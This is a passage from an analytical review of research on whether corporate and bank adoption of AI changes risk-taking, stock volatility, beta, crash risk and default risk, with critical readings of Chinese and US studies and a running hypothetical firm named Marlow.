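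The theory is about investors' technology, so a company could benefit without using any AI itself. Its own adoption would matter if it gave investors better information, for example through the more accurate earnings forecasts that Li, Ma and colleagues found. *Big Data and Firm Dynamics* (Farboodi, Mihet and colleagues, 2019) models the data that firms collect for themselves. In the model, large firms generate more data and experiment more, but small firms that use data well can overtake them if they can finance their early losses.

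More data processing might not reduce every kind of uncertainty. Huang and You (2026) set out to test whether funds that use AI concentrate on short-term signals, which could make share prices less informative about a company's long-term value. If they do, investors could become more certain about next quarter's earnings without learning much about the returns on a factory that will take ten years to pay for itself.

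### Predictions that data could test

If AI changes risk-taking through better prediction, volatility should rise among adopters that were cautious beforehand and fall among those that took a lot of risk. A regression that estimates one average effect for all firms would combine these changes and could show no effect even if both were large. Researchers could split firms by their volatility before adoption, but they would need to compare adopters with non-adopters that started with the same volatility, because unusually high or low volatility tends to move back toward the average anyway.

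Data on profits would help researchers distinguish good forecasts from overconfidence in bad ones. In every version of the Marlow example with useful forecasts, the average payoff rises, whether volatility goes up or down. If adopters become more volatile without becoming more profitable, overconfidence is a better explanation, particularly if their losses cluster in years when their markets changed. Researchers could also check whether forecast errors shrink before risk-taking changes, which would help distinguish the effect of better prediction from other reasons for higher volatility, such as AI creating growth options.

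If career fears explain the rise in risk, the rise should be largest where managers have the most to lose from a failure, for example because most of their wealth is in the company's shares. Under the model of insurance and protection, inventories should fall at firms with very accurate forecasts and might rise at firms with mediocre ones.

The theory of Begenau and colleagues implies that as investors' computing power grows, the cost of capital should fall more for large, old firms than for small, young ones, even if the large firms have not adopted AI. This can happen without any change in how much the firms' earnings vary. The model does not directly predict leverage or default because its firms raise money only by issuing shares. Large firms may both adopt more AI and attract more analysis from investors, so researchers who find cheaper capital among AI adopters would need to compare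 them with non-adopters of similar size and age.

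## Evidence on risk-taking by firms and banks

Chen and colleagues find that share prices moved 6.56% more at companies adopting AI, or about 3% more after allowing for differences between industries. They present the 6.56% as a "greater propensity to undertake risky projects", but they did not observe any projects.

### The sample and the measure of risk

The study started with 28,905 annual observations from 2010 to 2019 of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. It excluded 788 observations of financial firms, 9,921 with incomplete data and 1,581 of companies under "special treatment", a warning label that Chinese exchanges give to companies in trouble. Of the remaining 16,615 observations, 15.7% were of AI adopters.

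The study measures a company's risk-taking by the volatility of its stock, calculated as the standard deviation of its industry-adjusted annual returns over the five years centered on the observation year. The 2016 figure, for example, uses returns from 2014 to 2018. A company that adopted AI, took large risks and was delisted a year later would lack the returns needed to enter the sample, so the study would tend to miss any companies that failed because of AI.

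The five-year window also starts too early. For a company that adopted AI in 2016, the outcome includes returns from 2014 and 2015, which AI cannot have affected. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with the previous year's AI adoption and still found a positive link, but the window included returns from the year before the adoption they measured.

A company's figures for consecutive years, such as 2016 and 2017, share four of their five annual returns, so ten observations of one company contain much less information than one observation from each of ten companies. Researchers usually allow for this by clustering standard errors by firm, which tends to widen the margin of error. Chen and colleagues do not report doing so, and their results are probably less certain than the stated significance levels imply.

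Average volatility in the sample is also oddly low, at 0.061 (6.1%), for the annual returns of individual stocks. The figure would make more sense as weekly volatility, because 6.1% a week is about 44% a year (0.061 × √52). The comparisons below are percentages of the average, so they hold whatever the unit is.

### Where the 6.56% comes from

The gap between adopters and non-adopters depends heavily on what the researchers adjust for.

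| Adjustment | Extra volatility of adopters | Share of average volatility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0005 (not significant) | 0.9% |
| Firm traits and year | 0.004 | 6.6% |
| Firm traits, year and industry | 0.002 | 3.3% |
| Matching on firm traits | 0.0024 | 3.9% |

Without any adjustment, adopters were hardly more volatile than other companies, probably because the two groups come from different years. About 59% of the adopter observations are from 2018 and 2019, compared with 22% of the others, and the five-year windows for those two years begin after the Chinese stock market crash of 2015. Adopters therefore look less volatile than they would in a comparison within the same year, so adjusting for the year is reasonable.

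When Chen and colleagues control for the year and for traits such as size and debt, the gap grows to 0.004. They report this in their conclusion as 6.56%, which is 0.004 divided by the average of 0.061. But this estimate does not control for industry, and adoption varies widely between industries. They class 53% of observations in software and IT services as adopters, against 14% in manufacturing and 3% in utilities. Part of the 0.004 may therefore reflect differences between industries rather than AI adoption. Once they control for industry too, the gap falls to 0.002, or about 3% of the average. Allowing for rounding, it could be between 2.5% and 4%.

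Matching gives a similar gap of 0.0024. Chen and colleagues report that no significant differences remained between the two groups, but their figures show a small but statistically significant difference in the economic output of the companies' home provinces. A regression on the matched companies with industry and year effects again gives 0.002.

The figure to use is therefore 0.002, which is small, at about a twelfth of the standard deviation of volatility across the sample. In the same regression, being about 28% smaller is associated with the same extra volatility. The estimate drops to 0.001 when the sample stops in 2017, which keeps the pandemic years out of the five-year windows. Because both estimates are rounded, the drop could be trivial or more than half of the effect.

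Chen and colleagues include firm effects only in a check on beta, a stock's sensitivity to the market. The 0.002 estimate may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between companies, such as their founders' willingness to take risks.

### From volatile shares to risky projects

Even a well-estimated rise in volatility would not show that managers chose riskier projects, because share prices also move when investors change their minds. A company that starts writing about machine learning may attract speculators who buy on good news about AI and sell on bad news, while its factories and products stay the same. Debt can also raise volatility, but Chen and colleagues control for leverage, so this is less of a concern.

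Other researchers may omit these qualifications when they cite the result. For example, Rech and colleagues write that AI may encourage "greater strategic risk-taking". That phrase describes managers' decisions, whereas the result is about the standard deviation of stock returns.

Sales, earnings and cash flows became less volatile at firms that invested more in AI, compared with firms that invested less. This finding comes from *Artificial Intelligence Makes Firm Operating Performance Less Volatile* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2025), by the team that measured AI investment through employees' CVs. If adopters were choosing riskier projects, their sales and profits should have become more variable too.

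Both findings could be true. Better forecasts might steady a company's production and sales, while disagreement among investors about the value of its AI makes its share price more volatile. The studies also cover different companies and measure AI differently. But the result on sales and profits weakens the case for reading the Chinese result as evidence of riskier projects.

### Investment and perceived uncertainty

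Chen and colleagues also looked at investment, which reflects managers' decisions more directly. They predicted how much each company would normally invest based on its growth prospects, debt, cash, age, size, stock return and previous investment. They classified a company as underinvesting if it spent less than predicted and overinvesting if it spent more.

Companies that used more AI-related words in their reports underinvested by smaller amounts. The coefficient is −0.002, measured as a share of assets. For a company like Marlow, with assets of 100 million, going from 10 mentions of AI to about 29 would bring investment roughly 200,000 closer to the predicted amount. Chen and colleagues found no significant change in overinvestment and conclude that AI mainly reduces underinvestment. This would fit their theory that AI makes overcautious managers slightly more willing to take risks.

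However, the coefficient for overinvestment is also −0.002. It is not statistically significant because the estimate is less precise, with 6,285 observations instead of 8,560. The results are therefore not evidence that AI affects underinvestment more than overinvestment. If AI had made managers generally bolder, overinvestment should have increased. The estimates fit better with AI moving companies closer to the normal amount of investment, whether they had been investing too little or too much.

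In this model, "underinvestment" means spending less than similar companies usually do, and a company with no good projects may be right to spend less. The amount a company invests also doesn't show how risky its projects are, since replacing an old machine can cost as much as building a factory for an untested product.

The last part of the argument concerns perceived uncertainty. Chen and colleagues measured it by searching managers' discussion of the business in annual reports for sentences that mention both government policy and uncertainty. They then calculated uncertainty words as a share of that section's text.

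Adopters scored 0.011 lower on this measure, and each one-unit fall in the measure went with volatility that was 0.008 higher. Both links are statistically significant. To find how much of AI's effect runs through this channel, one multiplies the two steps:

0.011 × 0.008 = 0.000088

That is about 4% of the total effect of 0.002. Rounding could raise the share to 6 or 7% at most. Perceived uncertainty, measured this way, explains well under 10% of the link between AI and volatility. In line with this, the AI coefficient is still 0.002 after Chen and colleagues add perceived uncertainty to the regression.

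Even the 4% may be an overestimate. The measure is a share of words, so managers who add several paragraphs about their new software will lower it without feeling any more certain. It also covers only uncertainty about economic policy, so it would not have captured the better forecast of pump demand that changed the managers' minds in the Marlow example. The theory that better forecasts make managers bolder may still be right, but this is a weak test of it.

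Chen and colleagues do not report whether volatility rose most at companies where it had been low, or whether profits rose with it. Either would be a better test. They do find a larger gap among companies with tighter financing constraints.

### Chinese banks

Banks are useful for studying risk because lending involves deciding how much risk to take, and because regulators require them to hold equity against losses. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 listed Chinese banks from 2013 to 2024. The sample has only 227 annual observations, but these banks held about 61% of the Chinese banking sector's assets at the end of 2024.

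Their outcome is the bank Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The score is how many standard deviations a bank's return on assets (profit as a share of assets) would have to fall to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. It resembles the distance to default from the Marlow example, but uses accounting profits.

A bank with the sample's average figures has a return on assets of 0.86%, equity equal to 6.63% of assets, and a standard deviation of return on assets of 0.07 percentage points. Its Z-score is (0.86 + 6.63) ÷ 0.07, or 107. The lowest score in the sample is about 36. Taken literally, these scores imply that none of the banks was close to failure, so differences in the score mostly reflect how smooth their profits had been.

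Drăgan and colleagues measure AI intensity by counting words in annual reports that relate to AI, cloud computing and big data. They take the logarithm of each count, standardise it and average the three results. Two thirds of the index therefore covers technologies that a bank can use without any AI. The big data list even includes virtual reality and "credit investigation", which banks did long before they had machine learning. The AI list is the same 15 terms that Chen and colleagues used, so it has the same faults.

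With bank and year effects and a range of controls, a one-unit rise in the index is associated with a fall of 0.25 in the logarithm of the next year's Z-score, or about 22% in the score itself. The index has a standard deviation of 0.72, so a rise of one standard deviation is associated with a fall of about 0.18 in the logarithm, or about 17% in the score. Drăgan and colleagues describe the effect of a one-unit rise as that of one standard deviation. Each of the index's three parts has a standard deviation of about one, but their average varies less.

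The result does not depend entirely on cloud computing and big data. Taken separately, the AI terms have a larger coefficient (−0.22) than cloud computing (−0.12) or big data (−0.13), although the samples differ. The result also does not depend entirely on word counts. Drăgan and colleagues replaced the index with the share of a bank's assets invested in AI, which is a better check than most studies based on word counts have. A share one standard deviation higher was associated with a Z-score about 15% lower.

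### Did the banks choose more risk?

A Z-score can fall because a bank earns less, has less equity or has more variable profits. Drăgan and colleagues tested all three. A one-unit rise in AI intensity is associated with a standard deviation of profits that is 0.012 percentage points higher and a return on assets that is 0.022 percentage points lower. Equity as a share of assets did not change significantly. The banks' capacity to bear risk, as defined earlier, therefore stayed about the same while their profits became less steady.

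Of the two significant changes, the higher volatility accounts for almost all of the decline in the Z-score. For the average bank, the higher volatility alone would reduce the score from 107.0 to about 91, while the lower return alone would reduce it to 106.7.

For a bank's 2020 stability score, Drăgan and colleagues use its AI intensity in 2019 and the volatility of its profits from 2016 to 2019. They describe AI as predicting the next year's stability, but the part of the score that changes is this volatility, and three of its four years come before the year in which they measured AI. Banks with volatile profits in earlier years may have been more inclined to invest in new technology, or to write about it.

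Their robustness checks don't remove this problem. They recalculated the score with volatility over eight years, seven of which come before the year of the AI measure. The coefficient shrank from −0.25 to −0.18 and remained significant. A bank that scores high on AI in one year has often scored high before, so it may already have been using AI in some of those seven years. Still, if AI caused the volatility, one would expect including those years to shrink the coefficient more than this.

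It is also doubtful that the unsteady profits came from riskier lending. Regulators weight each kind of asset by its risk, and Drăgan and colleagues controlled for banks' risk-weighted assets. If AI had led banks into riskier assets, this control should have weakened the link between AI and the Z-score. The coefficient barely changed, from −0.253 to −0.260. Controlling for loan growth made no difference either. The weights are crude, so a shift towards riskier borrowers within one category might not show up in this measure. But the unsteady profits could also have come from the cost of installing new systems, which isn't risk-taking in any ordinary sense.

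The association was stronger at banks that relied more on loans from other banks, which can disappear quickly in a panic. Where interbank funding made up 5% of the total, a one-unit rise in AI intensity went with a Z-score about 15% lower, and where it made up 20%, the score was about 28% lower. The association was weaker at banks that had set aside more money relative to their bad loans. The score was about 31% lower at a bank whose provisions were one and a half times its bad loans, and 7% lower at a bank whose provisions were three and a half times its bad loans. The association was also weaker at banks with faster deposit growth and at banks with more liquidity, though the liquidity measure covers only foreign currency.

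Drăgan and colleagues use these results to argue that supervisors should watch AI adoption most closely at banks with weak buffers. This advice is sensible whether or not AI caused the volatility, because a bank with weak buffers is less able to absorb losses from any kind of mistake.

Two studies of US banks examine more directly whom banks lend to. Drăgan and colleagues cite a 2026 working paper by Rauf, who found that banks adopting AI expanded mortgage lending to riskier borrowers at higher interest rates, without having more bad loans. Williams (2025), in *How AI provides an edge in lending*, describes a study of small-business loans led by a University of Missouri economist. It found that banks that used more AI lent to businesses further from their branches, charged lower rates and had fewer defaults.

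These banks made loans that look riskier from the outside, apparently because they could pick out the borrowers who would repay. AI would therefore seem to have increased risk if it were measured by the type of borrower, but not if it were measured by defaults. Evidence on individual loans is much more informative than a Z-score about what risks managers choose, and the same evidence for Chinese banks would be useful.

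### Studies of "risk-taking capacity"

Some researchers say that AI improves a company's "risk-taking capacity". This term can mean the loss a company could absorb rather than the risk it chooses to take, so their claim does not necessarily support Chen and colleagues.

Du, Wei and Jin (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Enhance Corporate Financial Risk-Taking Capacity?*, use the phrase in this second sense, to mean the financial foundation and buffer that a company needs before it can take on risky projects. They measure it with the Altman Z-score, which is unrelated to the bank Z-score. The Altman score combines five ratios: working capital, retained earnings, operating profit and sales, each divided by total assets, and the market value of the company's shares divided by its liabilities. A higher score means the company is less likely to run into financial distress.

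Du and colleagues found that more frequent use of AI terms was associated with a higher score, based on 16,911 annual observations of Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2024. The coefficient is 0.038, with industry and year effects but no firm effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI terms is associated with a score about 0.2 higher, or roughly 4% of the average score of 5. As in the bank study, the word list goes well beyond AI and includes cloud computing, wearable products and the Internet of Things.

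Investors' enthusiasm for AI could produce some of this rise. Altman's original formula multiplies the ratio of share value to liabilities by 0.6. If the total value of Marlow's shares rose from 50 million to 67 million because investors liked its AI plans, while its liabilities stayed at 50 million, its score would rise by about 0.2. Marlow would have no more cash to survive a failed product than before, although it could raise money by selling new shares while the price was high.

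Du and colleagues conflate companies' capacity to take risks with their willingness to do so. They write that AI strengthens companies' "willingness to undertake strategic risks", and their list of variables calls the Altman score "corporate risk-taking". But the score does not measure willingness. A company that never launches a new product and saves its profits would score well, while one that spends its reserves on a risky project would probably score worse, at least until the project paid off.

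Du et al. and Chen et al. both report that AI increases "risk-taking", but they found different things. Du et al.'s result is the same kind of result as Liu, Gao and Chen's finding that AI lowers financial risk. It is consistent with projects becoming riskier, becoming safer or not changing.

Their explanation is weaker than their main result. They argue that AI works by making innovation more resilient, meaning that a company's patent filings become steadier and grow faster. Multiplying the two steps of each channel, as with perceived uncertainty above, gives about 0.0005 for both steadiness (0.001 × 0.477) and growth (0.026 × 0.019). Each is just over 1% of the total effect of 0.038, and the second step of the growth channel is not statistically significant.

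The link between AI and the Altman score weakens as a company's revenue becomes more variable, and the estimated link disappears when variability is slightly below the sample average. If that is right, AI is associated with stronger finances mainly at companies whose business was already steady, which need a buffer least.

Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interactions Between the Enterprise AI Transformation, Supply Chain Concentration*, also report a positive overall effect of AI on risk-taking capacity. However, the effect through supply chains should be negative, because AI makes a company less dependent on a few large suppliers or customers, and greater dependence goes with higher capacity. Sun and colleagues present capacity as part of making supply chains secure against pandemics and other crises, which suggests that they mean the ability to bear losses. But the term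 could also refer to volatility, which is what Chen and colleagues measured when they wrote of "risk-taking capacity".

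## Stock market risk: beta, firm-specific volatility and crashes

A company's share price moves partly because the whole market moves and partly because of news about the company. AI adoption could increase one kind of movement and reduce the other, in which case a study of total volatility would find little change.

The standard measure of the market part is beta:

β = cov(r, m) ÷ var(m)

Here r is the stock's return and m is the market's return over the same days. The variance, var, is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, cov, is positive if the stock tends to do well on the same days as the market. When the market rises or falls by 1%, a stock with a beta of 1.2 typically moves by 1.2% in the same direction.

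Beta also splits a stock's variance into two parts:

Total variance = β² × market variance + firm-specific variance

Suppose the market's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, and Marlow's shares have a beta of 1.2 and firm-specific volatility of 2%. The shares' total variance is 1.44 + 4 = 5.44, so their volatility is √5.44, or 2.33%. If beta rises to 1.25, volatility rises only to 2.36%, and a fall in firm-specific volatility from 2% to 1.97% would offset that increase. A company's beta can therefore rise without any visible change in its total volatility.

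Investors can remove most firm-specific risk by holding shares in many companies. If 100 companies each have firm-specific volatility of 2%, and their firm-specific price movements are unrelated, an equal investment in all of them has firm-specific volatility of 0.2%. Adding more companies does not remove the risk that beta measures, because market movements affect most companies at once.

### Growth options and other reasons for a higher beta

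Babina and colleagues found higher betas at companies that adopted AI, even though better forecasts could have lowered them. They attribute the higher betas to growth options, which are opportunities to expand later if conditions are good.

Suppose AI lets Marlow design a line of pumps that detect their own faults. The line would cost 45 million to launch and would be worth 60 million in a strong economy or 40 million in a weak one, with each equally likely. Marlow would launch it only in a strong economy, for a gain of 15 million, so the option to launch is worth 7.5 million on average. The value of the line varies by 20% either side of its average, but the value of the option varies by 100%, from nothing to 15 million. The fixed launch cost magnifies the swings, as debt does.

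If the new range and Marlow's existing business each have a beta of 1, the option has a beta of about 5. A company's beta is the average of its parts' betas, weighted by value. Ignoring debt, a business worth 100 million that also holds this option has a beta of about 1.28. Even an option worth 1.3 million would raise the beta by 0.05. Once Marlow launches the range, it owns an ordinary product line, so its beta falls back to 1.

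AI could also raise beta without creating any growth options. Companies that rely on the same datasets, cloud providers and models may run into trouble at the same time. Investors who treat AI shares as a group may buy and sell them together. Borrowing to pay for AI would also raise beta. High fixed costs have a similar effect because they make profits fall faster than sales in a downturn.

### US companies from 2010 to 2018

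The October 2025 draft of the study by Babina and colleagues covers 846 US listed companies outside the technology sector, so it leaves out Nvidia and other firms that mainly sell AI. The researchers calculated each company's beta from daily returns in 2010 and again in 2018, then compared the change in beta with the change in the share of employees whose CVs show AI skills.

An increase in the share of AI workers that was larger by one standard deviation (0.26 percentage points, or 26 more AI workers in a company of 10,000) was associated with a beta 0.05 higher. The researchers found the same 0.05 when they measured AI investment with job postings.

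The figure compares companies with one another, so it does not show that the betas of AI investors rose over time. The sample's average beta fell by 0.17 between 2010 and 2018, with companies that have more CVs given more weight, as in the regression. The beta of a company with AI investment one standard deviation above average would still have fallen, by about 0.12.

For most companies, 0.05 also overstates the difference AI made. Half had no increase in their share of AI workers, and three quarters had an increase of 0.1 percentage points or less. The top 1% had increases of at least 1.8 points. If the relationship is a straight line, their betas would be almost 0.4 higher than those of companies with no change. The estimate therefore depends a lot on a small number of companies that invested heavily in AI.

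The estimate is 0.11 without controls and half that when the researchers control for traits such as sales, cash, research spending and the local workforce. Differences they could not observe may account for some of the remaining link. But when they calculate beta from a model that also allows for three other common patterns in stock returns, the estimate stays between 0.05 and 0.06 with or without controls.

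### Do the betas behave like growth options?

A growth option gains value quickly when the economy improves, but once it is nearly worthless it can't fall much further. If AI investment creates growth options, it should therefore raise a company's beta more on good days for the market than on bad ones. Babina and colleagues found this pattern. When they measured AI investment from CVs, one standard deviation more of it was associated with a beta 0.08 higher on days when the market beat its average for the year and 0.04 higher on days when it did worse, a statistically significant difference. When they used job postings instead, the figures were 0.07 and 0.04, and the difference was not significant once they included all their controls.

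AI investors' downside beta is 0.04 higher, so their shares drop slightly more on bad days for the market than they otherwise would. This increase in beta is smaller than the increase on good days. They write that the shares of AI investors "do not drop as much when the stock market is doing poorly", which goes beyond their results.

News about AI should also affect beta, since progress in AI makes AI-based products more likely to succeed. The researchers counted AI stories on the Dow Jones newswire and split each year into days with more AI news and days with less. The increase in beta was 0.07 on days with more AI news and 0.03 on the others. It was also larger in months with unusually many Google searches for "artificial intelligence", at 0.07 compared with 0.04.

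The stock returns of companies that invested in AI also came to move more closely with those of growth stocks and less closely with those of value stocks. Growth stocks are expensive relative to the company's accounting value because investors expect it to expand, while value stocks are cheap by the same measure.

All of this fits the theory of growth options, but much of it would also fit investor enthusiasm about AI. If investors buy shares because they are excited about AI, those shares will become expensive and react to AI news, whether or not the companies have new products in prospect.

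### Testing the other explanations

The researchers recalculated beta in several ways to test rival explanations. The estimates below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, with all controls included.

| How they calculated beta | AI workers in CVs | AI job postings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Removing the effect of debt | 0.103 | 0.091 |
| Against a market index without AI investors | 0.053 | 0.047 |
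| Against a market index without the company itself | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Adjusting for infrequent trading | 0.026 (not significant) | 0.042 (significant at 10%) |

Debt does not explain the result, because the estimate roughly doubles when the researchers remove the effect of debt. This would happen if AI investors' debts had shrunk relative to the value of their shares. The researchers also found little sign that AI investors had higher fixed costs.

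The betas of companies that invested in AI rose even against an index that excluded such companies. This is the best evidence against common shareholders as the explanation, because if AI companies' shares moved together only because the same people traded them, their betas should not have risen against companies that had not invested in AI. The result is also evidence against shared data and suppliers as the explanation, although a large cloud outage could also hurt companies that do no AI work of their own. The betas rose by similar amounts against the companies' own industry (0.04), the technology sector (0.05) and all other industries (0.05), which suggests that the companies did not simply come to resemble technology companies.

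A second test of the role of common investors is weaker. Babina and colleagues compared companies with high and low institutional ownership, meaning shares held by funds and similar investors, and report a consistent rise in both groups. When AI adoption is measured from CVs, the estimate for the standard beta is twice as large for companies with high institutional ownership (0.088 compared with 0.042), but it is too imprecise to establish a difference. The test also uses ownership in 2010, before most funds had much interest in AI.

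Adjusting for infrequent trading halves the main estimate, which is then no longer significant. Some shares trade so rarely that their prices react to market news a day late, so the researchers added the market's returns on the day before and the day after. They attribute the weaker result to extra noise and to a downward bias for large companies, whose shares trade quickly. Noise in an outcome usually widens the margin of error without shrinking the estimate, so only the bias could explain why the estimate fell. The adjusted estimates remain significant, at 0.04 and 0.06, in the model that allows for other patterns in returns.

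Companies with high betas in 2010 did not later invest more in AI, which makes simple reverse causation unlikely. AI investors were also no more likely than other companies to disappear from the data by 2018, so the result does not depend on failed AI investors dropping out. But a company planning a bold expansion might have hired AI specialists for it, and the expansion could have raised the company's beta even without them.

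### Robots, IT and research spending

Babina and colleagues ran the same regression for other kinds of investment, because the result would have little to do with AI if any investment in technology raised beta. They found no significant effect for robotics (0.04), other information technology (−0.06), capital spending (−0.02) or research and development (R&D, 0.11). They suggest that robots and ordinary IT were mature by the 2010s, so companies that bought them were mostly using growth options they already had. R&D spending both creates growth options, through research, and uses them, through development.

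Their conclusion that AI was unique among these investments is too strong. The estimate for robotics is nearly as large as the one for AI, and the estimate for R&D is twice as large as the one for AI. The robotics and R&D estimates are statistically insignificant only because they are less precise. The contrast with other IT is more convincing because the estimate for other IT has the opposite sign.

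### After 2018

The researchers followed a portfolio that buys shares in the heavier AI investors and sells shares in all other companies, to see when betas changed. The portfolio's beta was fairly low in the early years and highest in 2017 and 2018. According to the theory, the beta should eventually fall as companies launch their products and the options turn into ordinary business. The data end too early to test this, and they predate generative AI.

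The study is also a poor guide to a long sell-off in AI shares. Its downside betas come from the worse days of 2010 and 2018, and neither year had a collapse like that of 2008. Investors who stayed calm about AI companies on ordinary bad days might react differently if they came to doubt the technology.

Common investors would be harder to rule out as an explanation in newer data, because AI companies now make up a much larger part of the US stock market and AI news therefore moves the index directly. Researchers could again remove companies that invest in AI from the index, but adoption is so widespread that few large companies would be left.

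### Chinese betas and the disagreement about volatility

In a check on their main result, Chen and colleagues also found higher betas among AI adopters. With industry and year effects, Chinese adopters' betas were 0.045 higher than other companies'. With firm effects, the gap was 0.021 and still statistically significant, so lasting differences between companies may explain about half of the original gap. The estimate based on the number of AI words fell only from 0.046 to 0.043. By that measure, a company's beta is about 0.04 higher when its mentions of AI rise from 10 to about 29.

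These betas use only the latest year of returns, so they avoid the five-year window that makes the study's volatility result hard to interpret. The figures are not directly comparable with the American 0.05 because the units of AI adoption differ. But researchers in two countries found higher betas using very different measures of AI, which makes this result more credible than the one on volatility.

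Chen and colleagues also use beta to measure risk-taking, but it is not a good measure. A carmaker that has sold the same luxury model for decades can have a high beta because its customers stop buying in recessions. A drug company that stakes everything on one clinical trial can have a low beta because the trial's result does not depend on the economy.

The two studies seem to disagree about volatility. Chinese adopters' shares were about 3% more volatile than those of comparable companies, whereas Babina and colleagues found no significant change in total volatility in the United States. Higher betas cannot explain much of the Chinese increase, because raising beta by 0.05 in the Marlow example raised volatility by only about 1%. Chen and colleagues also subtracted the industry's return from each company's return before calculating volatility, which removes much of the market's movement.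 Their measure is therefore closer to firm-specific volatility, which is where the two studies differ.

In the US study, daily firm-specific volatility fell by 0.14 percentage points for each one-standard-deviation increase in AI job postings, but this result is significant only at the 10% level. When AI adoption is measured from CVs instead, the change is close to zero. The researchers describe the pattern as a shift from firm-specific risk to market risk. The increase in beta is well supported, but the evidence that firm-specific risk fell is weak.

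The US and Chinese results may disagree less than they seem to. The US estimate for total volatility, based on CVs, is an increase of 0.01 percentage points, give or take about 0.13. For a share with daily volatility of 2.33%, like Marlow's, that range runs from a 5% fall in volatility to a 6% rise. The 3% increase found in China is well within it.

The studies also measure volatility over different periods. Chen and colleagues used annual returns over five years, while Babina and colleagues used daily returns within one year. A share that rises steadily for two years and then falls steadily for three can be volatile by the annual measure even if its daily returns vary little.

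### Other evidence on firm-specific risk

A more recent Chinese study, *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points towards lower firm-specific risk. It used a language model to identify, among more than 2.8 million patents, those for AI that companies design to assist employees, with ethical safeguards and attention to the interests of other groups. Between 2015 and 2023, listed companies with more of these patents had less firm-specific volatility.

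The effect is very small. A rise of one standard deviation (0.22) in the logarithm of one plus the number of patents goes with firm-specific volatility about 0.6% lower. Liu and colleagues write that the effect is 2.4 percentage points, but their table gives a coefficient of −0.0024. This means that a one-unit rise in the logarithm goes with volatility 0.24 points lower, which is about 3% of the average.

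The regression has no firm effects. It also does not control for a company's other AI patents, so it cannot show whether the human-centric design matters or whether any AI patent would have the same association. The sample size in one of the checks is puzzling. The researchers matched each company that had such patents with one that did not, and report 12,370 observations after matching. Given the average in their data, fewer than 750 observations can have any of these patents, so one-to-one matching should have left at most about 1,500.

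Liu and colleagues report that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. Hudson and Morgan (2024) found that companies more exposed to AI had lower firm-specific risk, because financial analysts treated AI as an issue affecting the whole market. This resembles the shift that Babina and colleagues describe. Boido and Aliano (2025) argue that exposure to AI may increase firm-specific risk, because adopting it uses resources and forces companies to reorganise.

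### Crash risk

Neither beta nor volatility shows whether a share is prone to sudden collapse. For example, a share that rises 3% in half of all weeks and falls 3% in the rest has an average weekly return of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. So does a share that rises 1% in nine weeks out of ten and falls 9% in the tenth, but only this second share is prone to crashes.

Stock price crash risk is a stock's tendency to fall suddenly and sharply. Researchers usually remove the market's movements from weekly returns and measure how lopsided the remaining returns are. The most common explanation for crashes is that managers hold back bad news until they can no longer hide it, and investors then learn all of it at once. AI could reduce crash risk if it helped auditors, analysts or the board find problems sooner.

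Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence innovation and stock price crash risk*, found that companies with more AI innovation had lower crash risk. They attribute this to stronger internal controls and greater transparency, and report that closer monitoring by boards and analysts explains part of the link. *Artificial Intelligence as a Risk Control Mechanism*, a 2026 preprint, reports a similar result for AI investment by Chinese non-financial companies between 2016 and 2024. The link was stronger where executives owned more shares and weaker where the chief executive had more power. This makes sense if AI helps uncover bad news but managers still decide whether to disclose it.

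Deng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Data empowerment and crash risk*, found lower crash risk at Chinese companies that were better at managing and using their data. These companies had steadier cash flows and less excessive debt. A company needs good data before it can make much use of AI, so some of the benefit that researchers attribute to AI may come from the company's data.

Openness is another possible explanation. A company that describes its technology in detail probably also hides less bad news, so measures of AI adoption based on companies' own reports may reflect a general willingness to disclose.

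*Tech for stronger financial market performance* (Li, Younas and colleagues, 2024) studies crash risk in an emerging market and recommends that regulators promote AI adoption to keep markets stable. Lower crash risk at individual companies is not enough to support this advice, because the usual measures of crash risk exclude market-wide movements. If AI reduces the bad news that companies hide but raises their betas, individual shares will crash less often but fall further together in a bad market.

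Tian and Nagayasu (2023), in *Financial Systemic Risk behind Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI helped limit the rise of systemic risk in China's financial industry. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some institutions spreads through the financial system. It is different from systematic risk, which beta measures. Their result concerns banks and other financial firms, so it does not contradict the finding of higher betas among American companies in other industries.

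### Do investors demand a reward for AI risk?

A risk is "priced" if shares more exposed to it earn higher returns on average, as compensation. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tested whether AI risks are priced, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about them from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the news into four subjects: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm, then estimated how each share reacts to unexpected changes in the coverage of each subject.

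Only misinformation was priced. Shares that reacted most positively to news about misinformation earned about 0.5% a month more than those that reacted most negatively, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The result is statistically significant in all 30 versions of one kind of test. When Shen compares portfolios of shares, 24 of 75 estimates are significant, 14 of them only at the 10% level.

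The label is misleading because the peaks in this coverage mostly reflect AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act. Shen therefore interprets more coverage as good news, a sign that the rules are becoming clearer. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer offer little protection when the rules are unclear, so investors would want a higher return for holding them. If more coverage were bad news, the same shares would protect investors against it and should earn less. The explanation therefore depends on Shen's interpretation of the news, which is based on examining the peaks.

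The difference in sensitivity between the portfolios also nearly disappeared within a month. The gap between the most and least exposed groups was 0.092 when Shen sorted the shares, but only 0.004 in the following month, when investors were supposedly earning their reward. It is hard to see why investors would demand half a percent a month for such a short-lived exposure.

Companies that do not use AI can also be sensitive to news about AI policy, and companies that do may not be, so the study does not show whether investors demand a higher return from companies that adopt AI.

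## Default risk, debt, and the talent and productivity channels

Shareholders gain when a company does much better than expected, but lenders only get back their loan plus interest, so lenders care less about volatility and more about whether the company might default. Research on default risk is even more divided than research on volatility. Two studies of Chinese listed companies measured AI adoption by job postings and estimated how close each company was to default, but they reached opposite conclusions.

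### How researchers measure the risk of default

The Altman Z-score, which the economist Edward Altman published in 1968, gives each of its five ratios a weight:

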